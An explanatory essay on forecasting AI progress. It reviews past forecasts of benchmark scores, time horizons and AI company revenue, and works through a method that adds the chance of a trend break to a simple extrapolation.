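In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in these fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the results for the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

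| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Rapid progress in language models caused all four misses, so the misses are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. But the forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

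Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast did considerably better, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. This supports using trends as a baseline, but it is weak evidence about AI, because most of the questions were on other subjects and many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suit simple rules.

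The AI Digest's 2025 survey was a better test of forecasts about AI alone. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on social media, predicted results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later published a review of their answers, and the table shows some of them. The higher score is in brackets where OpenAI's new o3 model had raised the best score while the survey was open.

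| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
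| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the four benchmarks, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. Predicting no change would have missed by 30, even starting from the o3 scores. These forecasters did much better than those in the 2022 tournament, but their task was easier because reasoning models already existed. They only had to adapt to a break in the trend, while the 2022 forecasters had to foresee one. They were also unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

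### For and against the trend

Extrapolating the trend has often been more accurate than arguments for a sudden change. For example, ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly compelling reasons to expect a time horizon of around eight hours by August 2025, because developers were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. The best model measured by then, GPT-5, reached little more than two hours. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

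Cotra's forecasts suggest that large revisions after one noisy measurement can be hasty. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up and forecast 24 hours, with a 60% interval from 15 to 40. After Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to the January forecast. They used new and harder tasks, so their estimate does not settle which forecast was better.

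The opposite danger is that relying on a trend can keep forecasts too close to what AI can do now. In 2022, no model was near gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, so past results gave little sign that one would reach it within three years. Ignoring the trend can also keep forecasts too close to present abilities. On Cybench, some forecasters argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the trend, and the median forecast was 20 points too low.

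Even a forecast that assumes steep growth can be too low, as happened with revenue. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, since the companies' annualised revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But the expected growth rate was also too low. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple each year, which gives at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, whereas it grew 4.8-fold.

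Trends have been a good guide over about a year for abilities that models already partly had, but a much worse one over several years or for abilities that had not yet shown up on any test. The choice of which growth rate to assume can matter more than any other judgement. If a time horizon of five hours doubles every seven months, it reaches 18 hours after 13 months, but if it doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 61 hours.

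People made all of these forecasts, so they do not show how training with a loss function affects the answers. A developer could test this by asking an AI forecaster similar questions before the results are known. Reusing the 2025 questions would risk testing its memory. The developer should also ask for a full distribution, to catch any absurdly high upper quantiles.

### Add a hazard to the trend

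A forecaster can combine the trend with an explicit estimate of the chance that it will break. The example below uses Epoch AI's index, with data up to 1 September 2026, to forecast the best score a year later.

1. Fit the trend to the current regime only. The line for reasoning models was at 165.2 on 1 September 2026 and was rising by 14.2 points a year, which gives 179.4 a year later. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs only to January 2027. If it kept widening at the same rate, it would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4 points by September.

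2. Estimate the hazard from past breaks. The index had one break in the 42 months from March 2023. Adding half a break and half a calm month, as in the KT estimator, gives 1.5/43, or 3.5% a month. Over a year this adds up to 35%.

3. Decide what a break would do. The last one raised scores by about 5 points and roughly doubled the slope, so assume that another speed-up would do the same. A slowdown might halve the slope. With only one past break to go on, adding one to each count makes a speed-up twice as likely as a slowdown.

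4. Calculate the result of each possibility. To keep the arithmetic simple, put any break halfway through the year. A speed-up then adds 5 points at once and 7 more by the end of the year, while a slowdown takes away 3.5.

5. Report the mixture, including the probability of an unusually high score. Here that means 190 or more.

| Possibility | Probability | Central forecast | Chance of at least 190 |
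|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 65% | 179.4 | 0.4% |
| Speed-up | 23% | 191.5 | 65% |
| Slowdown | 12% | 175.9 | Below 0.1% |
| Mixture | 100% | 181.8 (mean) | 15% |

The mean is only 2.4 points above the trend, so the two forecasts would look almost the same on a chart. But the hazard raises the chance of reaching 190 from 0.4% to 15%. As with the series that might jump by 20, a single-number forecast leaves out most of what the hazard adds.

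The hazard is a rough estimate. METR's longer record also has one generally accepted break, but over about 91 months, which gives a hazard of 18% a year and an 8% chance of reaching 190. Counting a second break in late 2025 raises the hazard to 51% a year and the chance to 22%. Leaving the hazard out is still riskier than getting it somewhat wrong, because under log loss a forecast of 15% has a better expected score than one of 0.4% whenever the true chance is above about 4%.

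The forecaster should also decide in advance which observations would change these numbers:

- **A record far from the trend.** Before any new data, the chance of a speed-up by 1 January 2027 is about 9%. The trend for that date is 170, while a speed-up in early November would give about 177. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a record of 176 would be seven times as likely after a speed-up as without one, which raises the chance of a speed-up to 40%. A record of 170 would lower it to under 1%.
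- **A long wait for a new record.** Since September 2024, the longest gap between records on the index has been 104 days. Half a year without one would be evidence of a slowdown, provided that Epoch AI was still testing the leading models.
- **Acceleration on other kinds of task.** If scores also sped up on WeirdML, or on work that computers cannot easily grade, the cause would probably be broader than training on checkable answers.
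- **A new training method.** A method that makes models much better at the same cost, as reasoning did, is a reason to raise the hazard before the trend has moved, and to fit a new line once several models use it.
- **Evidence from inside the companies.** Unredacted measurements of how much AI speeds up research would be especially useful, because that could change the slope before the public models show it.
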